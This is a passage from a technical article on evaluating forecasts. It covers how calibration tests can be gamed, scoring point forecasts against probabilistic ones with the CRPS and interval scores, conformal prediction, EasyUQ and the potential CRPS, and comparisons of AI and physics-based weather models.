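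The same trick gives perfect coverage. When $u$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, which happens 80% of the time, the central 80% interval runs from the impossibly low value to the impossibly high one, so it contains the outcome. Otherwise both ends are the same impossible value, and the interval misses the outcome.

Taylor tried this on 10,000 simulated series with 1,000 test forecasts each. Berkowitz's widely used calibration test rejected the strategic forecast in 4.9% of the series and the true model in 5.0%, about the 5% that chance alone would produce. When an honest forecaster estimated the model from only ten observations, the test rejected those forecasts in 63% of series and the strategic ones in 5%.

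Proper scores are a good defence against strategic forecasts because their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. In the series with 1,000 test forecasts, the average CRPS was 7.69 for the strategic forecast and 0.56 for the true model. The interval score would also penalise the huge widths. Plotting a few of the distributions would expose the trick too, though Taylor notes that people often skip this when there are many methods or series.

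He also proposes adding the forecast's own median to Berkowitz's test. The PIT value should be unrelated to anything known beforehand, but a strategic forecast with a very low median always has a high PIT value. The revised test rejected the strategic forecast in every series with at least 100 test forecasts. With only ten forecasts, it rejected the strategic forecast in about 93% of series, but it also rejected the true model in 32% or 65%, depending on the type of series. The test would therefore be of little use for judging P.

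Deliberate cheating is probably rare. An analyst is more likely to reject every method that fails a calibration test before looking at any scores, and so keep a vague forecast and discard an informative one that is slightly miscalibrated.

### When the rivals have no intervals

Azose and Raftery (2015), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration*, faced the same problem as an analyst comparing P with Q and R. Their model gives distributions for every country's net migration rate, and they knew of no other model that did so. They compared it with three models that gave no intervals: a gravity model, which predicts migration from population sizes, and two persistence models, one assuming that the latest migration rates will continue and the other that the latest numbers of migrants will.

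They had data for 197 countries in five-year periods from 1950 to 2010. They held back the most recent periods, fitted the models to the rest and compared the forecasts with what happened. For the MAE, they correctly used their own model's median as its point forecast. The errors below are in annual migrants per thousand people.

| Years held back | MAE, Bayesian model | MAE, better persistence model | MAE, gravity model | Coverage of Bayesian 80% intervals | Coverage of Bayesian 95% intervals |
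|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.24 | 3.57 | 4.70 | 91.4% | 96.4% |
| 15 | 4.76 | 6.30 | 6.57 | 84.9% | 93.4% |
| 30 | 5.12 | 5.82 | 12.32 | 77.2% | 89.3% |

Azose and Raftery report coverage only for their own model and put dashes in the table for the others, which makes it clear that they compare the methods only on MAE.

Azose and Raftery call the calibration reasonably good, which is right for 15 and 30 years. But at five years the 80% intervals contained 91% of outcomes, so they were probably too wide. With 197 countries, chance is an unlikely explanation unless the countries' errors are closely linked. The table would be more useful if it included the widths of the intervals. For example, India's net migration rate has historically been below 1 per thousand, but the model's 95% intervals for India extend to about 3 per thousand in either direction. Azose and Raftery defend this width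 by arguing that large countries are becoming more like the rest. They may be right, but such wide intervals would achieve high coverage even if the model contained little information about India.

Good coverage doesn't imply accurate point forecasts either. Anastasiadou, Zagheni and de Valk (2025), in *Including the gender dimension of migration is essential to avoid systematic bias*, predicted migration between pairs of countries with two probabilistic gravity-type models and two simple extrapolations. For the number of women migrating, the better gravity-type model had two to three times the scaled error of the extrapolations. A model with errors that large could still have perfect coverage if its intervals were wide enough.

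P's coverage also doesn't show how good Q's or R's intervals would have been. The fertility study could compare intervals because all five of its methods had them, including a simple trend whose intervals came from its past errors. The neural network and BayesTFR both had about the right coverage overall, but the network's interval scores were 6% to 7% better. That comparison would have been impossible if BayesTFR had given only point forecasts.

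If P's coverage held up over many more cases, it would show that its 80% intervals are reliable, but not that Q's forecasts are more uncertain. Q's errors in cases 1 to 9 never exceeded 6, so its owner might have given narrower intervals than P's if asked.

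## Can a point forecast be scored as if it were a distribution?

Q and R gave no intervals, but an analyst can put all three methods on one scale by treating each single number as a distribution with all its probability on that number. Q's forecast of 90 in case 10 then becomes a 100% chance of exactly 90. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of such a distribution equals the forecast's absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery therefore call the CRPS "a direct way of comparing deterministic and probabilistic forecasts". The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison gives a large advantage to the method whose forecasts include uncertainty.

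### What the CRPS measures

For every threshold $t$, a predictive distribution gives a probability $F(t)$ that the outcome will be $t$ or less. Once the outcome $y$ arrives, each of these events has either happened or not. The CRPS squares the gap between the probability and the result at each threshold, then adds up the squares over all thresholds:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}\big)^2\,dt$$

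The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}$ is 1 if the outcome is $t$ or less and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the outcome.

Suppose the baker's point forecast is 200 loaves and customers want 208. Treated as a distribution, the forecast puts the probability that demand is at or below a threshold at 0 for every threshold below 200 and at 1 for every threshold from 200 upwards. These probabilities match the outcome below 200 and from 208 upwards. Between 200 and 208, the forecast probability is 1 but demand was above the threshold, so the squared gap is 1. This range is 8 loaves wide, so the CRPS is 8, which is the absolute error.

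The score has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent random draws from the forecast distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. It rises if the distribution is far from the outcome, and also if it is wide. The second term depends only on the forecast's spread, and subtracting it partly offsets the penalty for a wide distribution. For a point forecast $x$, every draw equals $x$, so the first term is $|x-y|$ and the second is zero.

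Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by hiding uncertainty. P's first term averages 10.1 over the ten cases, but it would average 9.3 if P had reported only the centres of its distributions. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in the "predictive model choice criterion", which adds a forecast's variance to its squared error. On that criterion, P would score 274 with its distributions and 192 with the centres alone.

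### Why the logarithmic score does not work

The logarithmic score, another common measure for distributions, is the logarithm of the probability or probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. The score falls to minus infinity if that probability was zero, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. A point forecast gives zero probability to everything except one value, so a single miss of any size makes its average score minus infinity. Q and R miss in all ten cases, so they would get the same score.

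One possible fix is to set a minimum score, as the US influenza forecasting challenge FluSight did by raising any score below −10 to −10. Q and R would then both get −10 every time. Bracher and colleagues note that the minimum also makes the score improper, meaning that forecasters may gain by misreporting their beliefs. Another fix is to replace each number with a very narrow normal distribution, but the score then depends on the standard deviation chosen. For an error of 4, the logarithmic score is about −9 if the standard deviation is 1 and about −799 if it is 0.1.

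Exact hits cause the opposite problem, because a spike on the right value can have unlimited density. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which the outcomes could take only certain values, and the logarithmic score rewarded entrants for placing artificial spikes on those values.

The logarithmic score also ignores how far a forecast is from the outcome. If demand is 201, point forecasts of 200 and 2,000 score equally badly, whereas their CRPS values are 1 and 1,799. This matters for full distributions too. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and the other with a mean of 80 and a smaller spread. The first has a slightly better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 a little less implausible. The second does better on a close relative of the CRPS, scoring 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better),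 because it was nearer to 190. They argue that the second would have been more useful for planning hospital beds.

### The ten cases on one scale

For a normal distribution, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the outcome lies $z$ standard deviations from the centre, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

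where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. In case 1, P's error is 5 and its standard deviation is about 5.5, so $z$ is about 0.92 and the CRPS is 3.0. In case 10 the CRPS is 27.6.

| Average score | P's distributions | P's centres only | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten cases | 6.0 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Without case 10 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

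The last three columns are MAEs. P leads Q by 4.8 over all ten cases. P's centres account for 1.5 of this (10.8 minus 9.3). The other 3.3, more than two thirds of the lead, comes from P's stated uncertainty, which Q did not supply.

This credit depends on how wide the distributions are. If P's distributions had been ten times as wide, its mean CRPS would have been about 17.5, worse than both rivals. P received the credit partly because its distribution for case 10 was much wider than its others.

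Without case 10, however, changing the measure reverses the ranking. Q's forecasts miss the outcomes by 4.2 on average and P's by 5.9, but P has the better CRPS. The counts over all ten cases also reverse. Q is nearer than P in eight cases, but P's CRPS is below Q's absolute error in eight, though in case 4 by less than 0.02. An analyst who reported only the CRPS would give readers the false impression that P is usually more accurate than Q.

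### The gap that a point forecast starts with

The size of this advantage is easiest to see when two forecasters have the same information. Both know the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, but one reports the whole distribution and the other reports only its centre.

For the first forecaster, the outcome behaves like another draw from the forecast distribution, so the expected value of $|X-y|$ is the same as that of $|X-X'|$. The expected CRPS is therefore half the average distance between two draws. The difference between two independent draws is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. This gives

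$$\tfrac12 E|X-X'| = \tfrac12\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi} \approx 0.564\,\sigma$$

The second forecaster's expected score is the MAE of the centre, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $0.798\,\sigma$. The first forecaster's expected score is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707, times that. A rival who gives only points therefore needs errors about 29% smaller to tie. If the rival's errors are also normal, their variance must be half as large, which would be a big improvement in most fields.

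The figure depends on the shape of the distribution. If the point forecaster reports the median, it is 33% for a uniform distribution and 24% for the lognormal distribution used earlier. It can't exceed 50%, because two random draws are on average at least as far apart as one draw is from the median.

The forecaster with a distribution doesn't need to be well calibrated to benefit. Suppose the centre is right but the stated standard deviation is $s$ instead of $\sigma$. The expected CRPS is then

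$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2} - \frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}$$

This is lower than the point forecaster's score whenever $s$ is less than $2\sqrt2$ (about 2.8) times the correct value. A forecaster who states half the correct spread still scores 24% better than one who states none, and one who states double scores 18% better. Most of the penalty on Q is therefore for giving no spread, and a rough guess would have avoided much of it.

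### Zero-width intervals

The penalty is harsher if the analyst treats Q's forecasts as prediction intervals of zero width. The 80% interval score is the interval's width plus 10 for each unit by which the outcome misses the interval. Q's intervals have no width but miss by 10.8 on average, so Q scores 108. R scores 139. P scores 29.6, of which 18.6 is for width and 11 is for misses. Q's score is 1.8 times P's on the CRPS and 3.6 times P's on the interval score.

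The gap is even larger for intervals with higher stated coverage, because the penalty for each unit missed is $2/\alpha$. At 95% coverage, the penalty is 40 per unit, and for a point forecast it applies to the entire error.

Bracher and colleagues describe a score that combines several intervals. The weighted interval score (WIS) uses the predictive median $m$ and $K$ central intervals, where interval $k$ should miss the outcome with probability $\alpha_k$ and has the interval score $\text{IS}_k$:

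$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_k\right)$$

With many evenly spaced levels, the WIS is close to the CRPS. For a point forecast, each interval score is $2/\alpha_k$ times the absolute error, and the weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels that factor. The sum in brackets is then $K+\frac12$ times the absolute error. Dividing by $K+\frac12$ leaves the absolute error, whichever intervals the analyst includes.

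P's score, and therefore the gap, depends on which interval levels the analyst includes. The table shows how much a point forecaster must reduce their error to tie with a calibrated normal forecast.

| Score | Errors must be smaller by |
|---|---|
| Interval score, 50% interval | 20% |
| WIS from nine quantiles (10%, 20%, ..., 90%) | 23% |
| CRPS | 29% |
| WIS from 23 quantiles, including 1% and 99% | 37% |
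| Interval score, 80% interval | 56% |
| Interval score, 95% interval | 85% |

An analyst who reports that a probabilistic method beat a point forecast by 30% on one of these scores should therefore also report how much of that improvement any calibrated forecast with the same centre would have achieved.

### Is the penalty deserved?

Defenders of the penalty can argue that a forecast should be judged as delivered. The baker can't tell from a forecast of 200 loaves how likely she is to run out. If the organisers of a contest invite distributions and announce that they will use the CRPS, an entrant who sends only a number has ignored the instructions and has little cause for complaint, especially as a crude spread would have avoided most of the penalty.

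The objection is that if the request was for one number, the analyst invents both the zero-width distribution and the certainty it expresses. A sensible user would not take the number literally either. A baker who had followed Q for a year would know roughly how far off it tends to be and would bake some extra loaves. The CRPS of a zero-width distribution therefore understates how useful Q's forecasts could be to her.

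These positions address different questions. Scoring Q's numbers as distributions shows how useful they would be to someone who needed probabilities and treated each number as certain, but not whether P or Q predicts the cases better. To test that, the analyst should compare P's medians with Q's numbers on absolute error, or give Q's numbers a distribution before scoring them, as Gneiting and colleagues did with weather models.

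The strength of the objection depends mostly on what the forecaster was asked to provide. Gneiting's rule that evaluators should disclose the measure in advance applies here as much as to the choice between mean and median. For old published forecasts, whose makers had no chance to give a distribution, the penalty is hard to justify as a judgement of the method. An analyst who reports P's CRPS of 6.0 beside Q's 10.8 should also report the 9.3 for P's centres, so that readers can see how much of P's lead comes from its centres and how much from its spread.

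### What epidemic forecasters do

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States, asks teams for a median and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. Bracher and colleagues explain that the Hub scores these with the weighted interval score (WIS) and point forecasts with the absolute error. Teams should therefore submit their median as the point forecast.

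The WIS and the absolute error are both on the scale of the data, which is convenient but makes it easy to compare numbers that are not alike. If one team has a WIS of 70 deaths and another has an absolute error of 100, their medians may be equally accurate, or the first team's may be less accurate. With the Hub's 23 quantiles, which produce the 37% gap in the table, a calibrated normal forecast with a WIS of 70 would have a median that misses by about 111 on average.

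Descriptions of the WIS in words need similar caution. Bracher and colleagues say that the forecasts from two models in the 2016–17 FluSight challenge were off by 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points on average, after allowing for the stated uncertainty. Without that qualification, a reader would take these for ordinary errors.

### What time-series benchmarks do

Benchmarks for general forecasting models face the same problem on a larger scale. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 baseline models on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. It adds a probabilistic output to the neural networks where possible. Otherwise, it treats the point forecast as a single random sample, which makes it a distribution of zero width. It then ranks all the models by CRPS.

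The results for transport data show how much this can matter. N-BEATS, a neural network designed to produce point forecasts, was probably one of the converted models. It had the lowest percentage error of the 18 model versions in the main table. Its error was 0.760 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. On CRPS it came 13th with a score of 0.641, while the best model scored 0.478. Part of the drop in rank may be due to the change from percentage errors, which favour low forecasts. But GIFT-Eval approximates the CRPS from a set of quantiles, typically nine, and with nine quantiles, replacing a point forecast with a calibrated normal distribution around it would lower the score by about 23%. With that reduction, N-BEATS would have scored about 0.50 and come third.

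*$t_0$* (2026) calls GIFT-Eval the standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models and sorts the models in its results table by CRPS. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) uses the same approximation of the CRPS, and also reports MASE, the scaled absolute error, for point forecasts. With both scores, readers can at least check whether a model does much worse on CRPS than on MASE.

*Chronos* (2024) scores models on both point and probabilistic forecasts "whenever possible", using the median as each probabilistic model's point forecast. For models that produce only simulated futures, it estimates the quantiles from 20 of them. Using few samples adds a small part of the penalty that point forecasts receive. With $m$ samples from a calibrated distribution, the expected CRPS is $1+1/m$ times that of the full distribution, so it is 5% higher with 20 samples and twice as high with one.

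*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 tasks with separate ranking tables for MASE and scaled quantile loss. The scaled quantile loss scores nine quantiles and divides by the same scale as MASE. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also shows the benchmark's leaderboard in two panels, each sorted by its own measure.

CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, shows why the separation is useful. It ranks tenth of 21 models on MASE and 15th on the quantile loss, and its average win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, falls from 52.4% to 34.4%. Its errors are 23.7% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's on MASE and 23.0% lower on the quantile loss. Its rank fell because other models beat that baseline by more on the quantile loss than on MASE. For the leading model, Chronos-2, the reduction in error rose from 35.5% to 47.3%. Shchur and colleagues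 say that they give a model the baseline's score if it crashes or runs out of time, but not how they handle a model without quantiles of its own. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether CatBoost is bad at estimating uncertainty or nobody set it up to do so.

Point forecasts are better left out of a calibration comparison. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares its model's calibration only with that of models that can produce extreme quantiles, and finds its own model the best calibrated on 23 of 24 combinations of measure and interval. A point forecast treated as a distribution has zero-width intervals, which would almost never contain the outcome, so including point forecasts would have given the new model easy wins without further testing its calibration.

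## Can point forecasts be given distributions after the fact?

Q's owner gave no intervals, but Q's errors show roughly how wide they should have been. For each case, the analyst can use the eighth smallest of Q's absolute errors in the other nine cases as the half-width of an 80% interval. For case 1, the other errors are 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 70, so the interval extends 6 on either side of Q's forecast. The half-width is also 6 for cases 2 to 8. It is 5 for cases 9 and 10, because each leaves out one of Q's two largest errors.

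These intervals contain 8 of the 10 outcomes, as many as P's. Q misses by 1 in case 9 and by 65 in case 10. Its average interval score is 77.6, against 29.6 for P (lower is better). But over cases 1 to 9, Q averages 12.9 and P 15.1, so P's lead comes entirely from case 10, where P scores 160 and Q 660. P's forecast was nearer to the outcome in that case, and P had also widened its interval from 14 to 60 before anyone knew the outcome. With its usual width, P would have scored 344. Q's intervals can't widen for a hard case, because their width depends only on Q's errors in the other cases.

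Q's coverage is weaker evidence than P's because the rule almost guarantees it. An outcome falls outside its interval only if the error is one of the two largest of the ten, so any method without tied errors will cover exactly 8 out of 10, however bad its forecasts are. R's intervals under the same rule extend 13 or 14 on either side and also cover 8 outcomes. For intervals built this way, the analyst should compare the scores and ignore the coverage.

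### Conformal prediction

The rule is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods for adding intervals to any forecasting method. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general version. With $n$ errors and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the error in position

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

when one sorts the errors from smallest to largest, with the brackets meaning "round up". For nine errors and 80% coverage, this is $0.8\times10=8$. If the new case is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the forecasts. Poor forecasts simply get wide intervals.

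Small samples limit the coverage that the rule can guarantee. A 95% interval from nine errors would need the tenth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee 95% coverage. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 errors.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its joint distribution, and notes that exchangeable data lead to exchangeable errors. A bakery whose sales are growing would probably violate this, since its recent errors would tend to be larger than its old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the resulting loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum over the past cases. Each term in the sum measures how much the distribution of the errors would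 change if that case and the new one swapped places, so giving little weight to old, dissimilar cases can help. However, an analyst can rarely calculate the bound, because these changes are rarely known.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guaranteed coverage is an average over easy and hard cases, so intervals of constant width can achieve it while missing the outcome in nearly all the hard ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe a remedy that divides each error by an estimate of that case's uncertainty, applies the rule to these scaled errors, and multiplies the result by the estimate for the new case.

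Q supplies no such estimate. The analyst could use P's half-widths for Q, which would widen Q's interval in case 10 from 5 to about 21 on either side and lower Q's average score from 77.6 to 64.5. But that would give Q credit for P's information about which cases are hard.

### Isotonic distributional regression

One way to build a full distribution for Q, rather than a single interval, is to add each of its past errors, positive or negative, to the new forecast. The distribution then has the same shape every time, and only its position changes. That may be adequate for temperature, but a forecast of 1 mm of rain would have a substantial probability of negative rainfall.

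In *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) let the shape of the distribution vary. Their method, EasyUQ, is a special case of isotonic distributional regression. It needs only a record of forecasts and outcomes, and it has no settings to tune. It assumes that the probability of the outcome exceeding any given threshold never falls as the forecast rises.

Suppose a baker has four past forecasts, 140, 170, 190 and 250 loaves, and the outcomes were 180, 210, 120 and 260. EasyUQ takes each outcome in turn as a threshold and marks every case with 1 if its outcome was at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For a threshold of 180, the marks are 1, 0, 1, 0, in order of the forecasts. EasyUQ assumes that the probability of an outcome at or below 180 can't rise as the forecast rises, but the marks rise from 0 to 1 between the second and third cases. It therefore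 replaces those two marks with their average, giving 1, ½, ½, 0.

For a threshold of 120, the marks are 0, 0, 1, 0. Averaging the second and third gives 0, ½, ½, 0, which still rises from the first case to the second. Pooling the first case with those two gives ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0. This procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The thresholds of 210 and 260 need no pooling.

| Forecast | Outcome | 120 or less | 180 or less | 210 or less | 260 or less |
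|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 180 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 170 | 210 | ⅓ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 190 | 120 | ⅓ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 260 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a predictive distribution. A forecast of 170, for example, gives a one in three chance of 120 loaves, a one in six chance of 180 and an even chance of 210. EasyUQ interpolates when a new forecast falls between two old ones. A forecast of 220 is halfway between 190 and 250, so its probability of 180 or less is ¼.

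A formula gives the same probabilities directly. With the forecasts in increasing order, the probability in case $j$ of an outcome at or below $z$ is

$$\hat F_j(z) = \min_{k\le j}\;\max_{l\ge j}\;\frac{1}{l-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{l}\mathbf{1}\{y_i\le z\}$$

The fraction and sum are the average mark over a block of neighbouring cases from $k$ to $l$ that includes case $j$.

At each threshold, pooling produces the probabilities with the smallest squared distance from the marks among all those that respect the order. The CRPS adds up these squared distances over all thresholds, so on the cases used for fitting, no other set of distributions that respects the order can have a lower average CRPS.

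The order assumption fails when two normal distributions have different spreads, because they cross somewhere and neither is higher than the other at every threshold. Walz and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because spreads usually vary only a little, which puts the crossing far out in the tails. The violation would be more serious in a case like the tenth, where P's spread was more than four times its usual size.

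### How much does adding a distribution help?

Walz and colleagues tested EasyUQ on forecasts of temperature (in kelvin) at locations around the world and rainfall (in millimetres) at Frankfurt airport. The point forecasts came from the high-resolution, physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The researchers fitted the distributions on earlier years, scored them on later ones, and compared the results with those of a conformal method and ECMWF's 51-run ensemble. The table gives the average CRPS, which for point forecasts equals the mean absolute error.

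| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days ahead | Temperature, 5 days ahead | Rain, 1 day ahead | Rain, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution model, single number | 0.998 | 1.543 | 1.125 | 1.686 |
| The same with conformal distributions | 0.731 | 1.123 | 0.850 | 1.100 |
| The same with EasyUQ | 0.736 | 1.122 | 0.732 | 1.001 |
| Ensemble | 0.696 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.981 |

For rain, the conformal figures are for distributions with any negative rainfall moved to zero.

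For temperature, giving the single forecast an EasyUQ distribution lowers its score by 26% or 27%. This is close to the 29% difference between the score of a calibrated normal distribution and that of its centre used as a point forecast. Three days ahead, the ensemble's score is 30% lower than that of the raw single forecast, but only 5% lower than that of the single forecast with an EasyUQ distribution. Any reasonable distribution would therefore have produced most of the ensemble's apparent advantage.

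Conformal prediction does as well as EasyUQ for temperature, where errors have a similar spread from day to day, but clearly worse for rain. For rain one day ahead, the single forecast beats the ensemble when EasyUQ is used to turn it into a distribution, but loses when conformal prediction is used.

### The potential CRPS

EasyUQ normally learns from past cases, but an analyst may have no forecasts from before the evaluation period. Gneiting and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison of data-driven and physics-based weather models, fit it to the evaluation cases themselves. They call the resulting average score the potential CRPS:

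$$\text{PC} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \text{CRPS}(\hat F_i, y_i)$$

The scores in the baker's four cases are 6.7, 14.2, 34.2 and 0, so the potential CRPS, which is their mean, is about 13.8 loaves. The mean absolute error of the original forecasts is 40 loaves.

The potential CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and its worst possible value is half the average difference between two outcomes:

$$\text{PC}_0 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j} |y_i-y_j|$$

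The sum counts each pair of outcomes once. A forecaster who always gave the overall distribution of the outcomes would get this score. For the baker it is 28.1, so the baker's forecasts have a skill of $1-13.8/28.1$, or 51%.

The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling them all, adding 60 or taking their logarithms would leave it unchanged. This makes it much less important which number a forecaster was trying to report. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with skewed distributions that depended on a "weather state" and scored four forecasters who all knew the state but reported different numbers.

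| Number reported | RMSE | MAE | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile of the outcome | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

The four numbers always rise and fall together, so they carry the same information and have the same potential CRPS. The one with the lowest RMSE is not the one with the lowest MAE, and the 90% quantile scores very badly on both, although anyone who knew it was a 90% quantile could have used it just as well as the others.

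### GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the high-resolution model

Gneiting and colleagues applied the measure to WeatherBench 2, a public archive of weather forecasts for 2020. They compared ECMWF's high-resolution model with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, two neural networks trained on past weather. The comparison covered forecasts of surface pressure, temperature and wind speed from one to ten days ahead. They fitted EasyUQ separately at each point on a global grid.

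When all three models started from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions, GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for every variable at every range. Pangu-Weather generally did better than the physics-based model on pressure and wind but worse on temperature. GraphCast's advantage over the physics-based model, at least, therefore does not depend on RMSE favouring models trained to minimise squared error.

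Biegert and colleagues point out in their work on extremes that the version of GraphCast used in this comparison had been fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021. That period includes the evaluation year, which weakens the comparison. Another version had not been trained on data from 2020 and started from a different estimate of current conditions. It also came first on pressure and wind, but for temperature the ranking depended on which estimate of the actual weather was used as the outcome.

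Gneiting and colleagues also found that the potential CRPS of the high-resolution model was very close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble at each location. If that held generally, an analyst could estimate how good a probabilistic version of Q would be without building one. But the agreement depends on two errors offsetting each other. Fitting to the evaluation cases makes the potential CRPS too optimistic, while using only the point forecast makes it too pessimistic, because an ensemble contains more information. The first error was slightly larger one day ahead, and the second was larger at seven and ten days. The two errors may not cancel for sales or waiting times.

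### Ensembles made from older forecasts

In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) build distributions without statistical fitting. A weather model that runs twice a day makes many forecasts for the same moment. The researchers treat nine of these forecasts, started 12 hours apart, as an ensemble, called a lagged ensemble. For a nominal range of five days, its members started between three and seven days before the outcome.

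In Brenowitz and colleagues' tests on 2018 weather, the neural networks GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both appeared to beat the high-resolution model on the RMSE of single forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage grew with the range. On the CRPS of the lagged ensembles, the three were virtually tied, and Pangu-Weather was often slightly ahead in forecasting the height of an air pressure level. GraphCast's ensemble had less spread for a given accuracy. Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that the cause was its training, which penalised squared errors up to three days ahead and so rewarded smooth forecasts close to the average of the possibilities. They tested this by training another neural network on progressively longer ranges. Its RMSE fell considerably, but its CRPS improved much less because the spread of the ensemble collapsed.

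GraphCast's lead on the potential CRPS does not necessarily contradict its tie here, because the variables and years were different and the two measures treat spread differently. EasyUQ replaces a model's spread with one learned from outcomes, so a model's forecasts can become less varied without worsening its score, provided their order remains informative. A lagged ensemble keeps the model's own variety, so the score gets worse if there is too little.

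Lagged ensembles have an advantage over real ones because some of their members start later than the nominal range allows. This is why the lagged ensemble of ECMWF's model beat the operational ensemble on average at a nominal five days. Gneiting and colleagues criticise the method for overestimating operational performance. This bias is a good reason not to compare a lagged ensemble's score directly with P's, but it matters less when all the competitors are lagged ensembles with the same starting times.

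For Q, the method would need several forecasts of each outcome. A baker who forecasts Saturday's demand on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday has these, but most point forecasts are published without earlier versions.

### Extreme weather

Biegert and colleagues adapted the potential CRPS to extremes by counting only thresholds above some high value $t$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int_t^\infty\big(\hat F_i(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y_i\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

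The average still includes cases where nothing extreme happened, and a distribution that gave a high probability to an extreme in those cases scores badly. This avoids the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. For low extremes, the integral covers thresholds below $t$ instead.

On the 2020 data, GraphCast beat the high-resolution model in forecasting monthly records for every variable, type of record and range. GraphCast and FuXi, another neural network, generally had the best scores. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

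Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated the conflict in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* by scoring the same forecasts in several ways. They compared the physics-based high-resolution model with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a third neural network, Aurora, on monthly records over land in 2022, a year not included in any of the networks' training data. The physics-based model generally had the lowest squared error when they scored only records that occurred. At longer ranges, it did worst on a version of squared error that focuses on values beyond the record but also counts false alarms. No model was consistently best on the weighted potential CRPS.

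The models made different kinds of mistake, as the figures for heat records show.

| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution model | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics-based model forecast too many heat records and the networks too few. Scoring only the records that occurred leaves out the physics-based model's false alarms, while the squared error that includes false alarms penalises them more heavily than misses. Biegert and colleagues separated how informative each model's forecasts were from how well calibrated they were. The models were similarly informative, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat less so, and most of the difference in scores came from calibration.

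The potential CRPS is therefore insensitive to the main difference between these models. This is an advantage if a weather service will correct the forecasts statistically before using them, but a user who takes them at face value will still get the missed records and false alarms. The results for 2022 also weaken the case that neural networks are generally better at forecasting extremes, since the physics-based model did best at short ranges even on the weighted potential CRPS. But the estimate of the actual weather used in that test came from ECMWF's own system, which probably favoured ECMWF's model slightly.

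### How much does fitting to the evaluation cases flatter?

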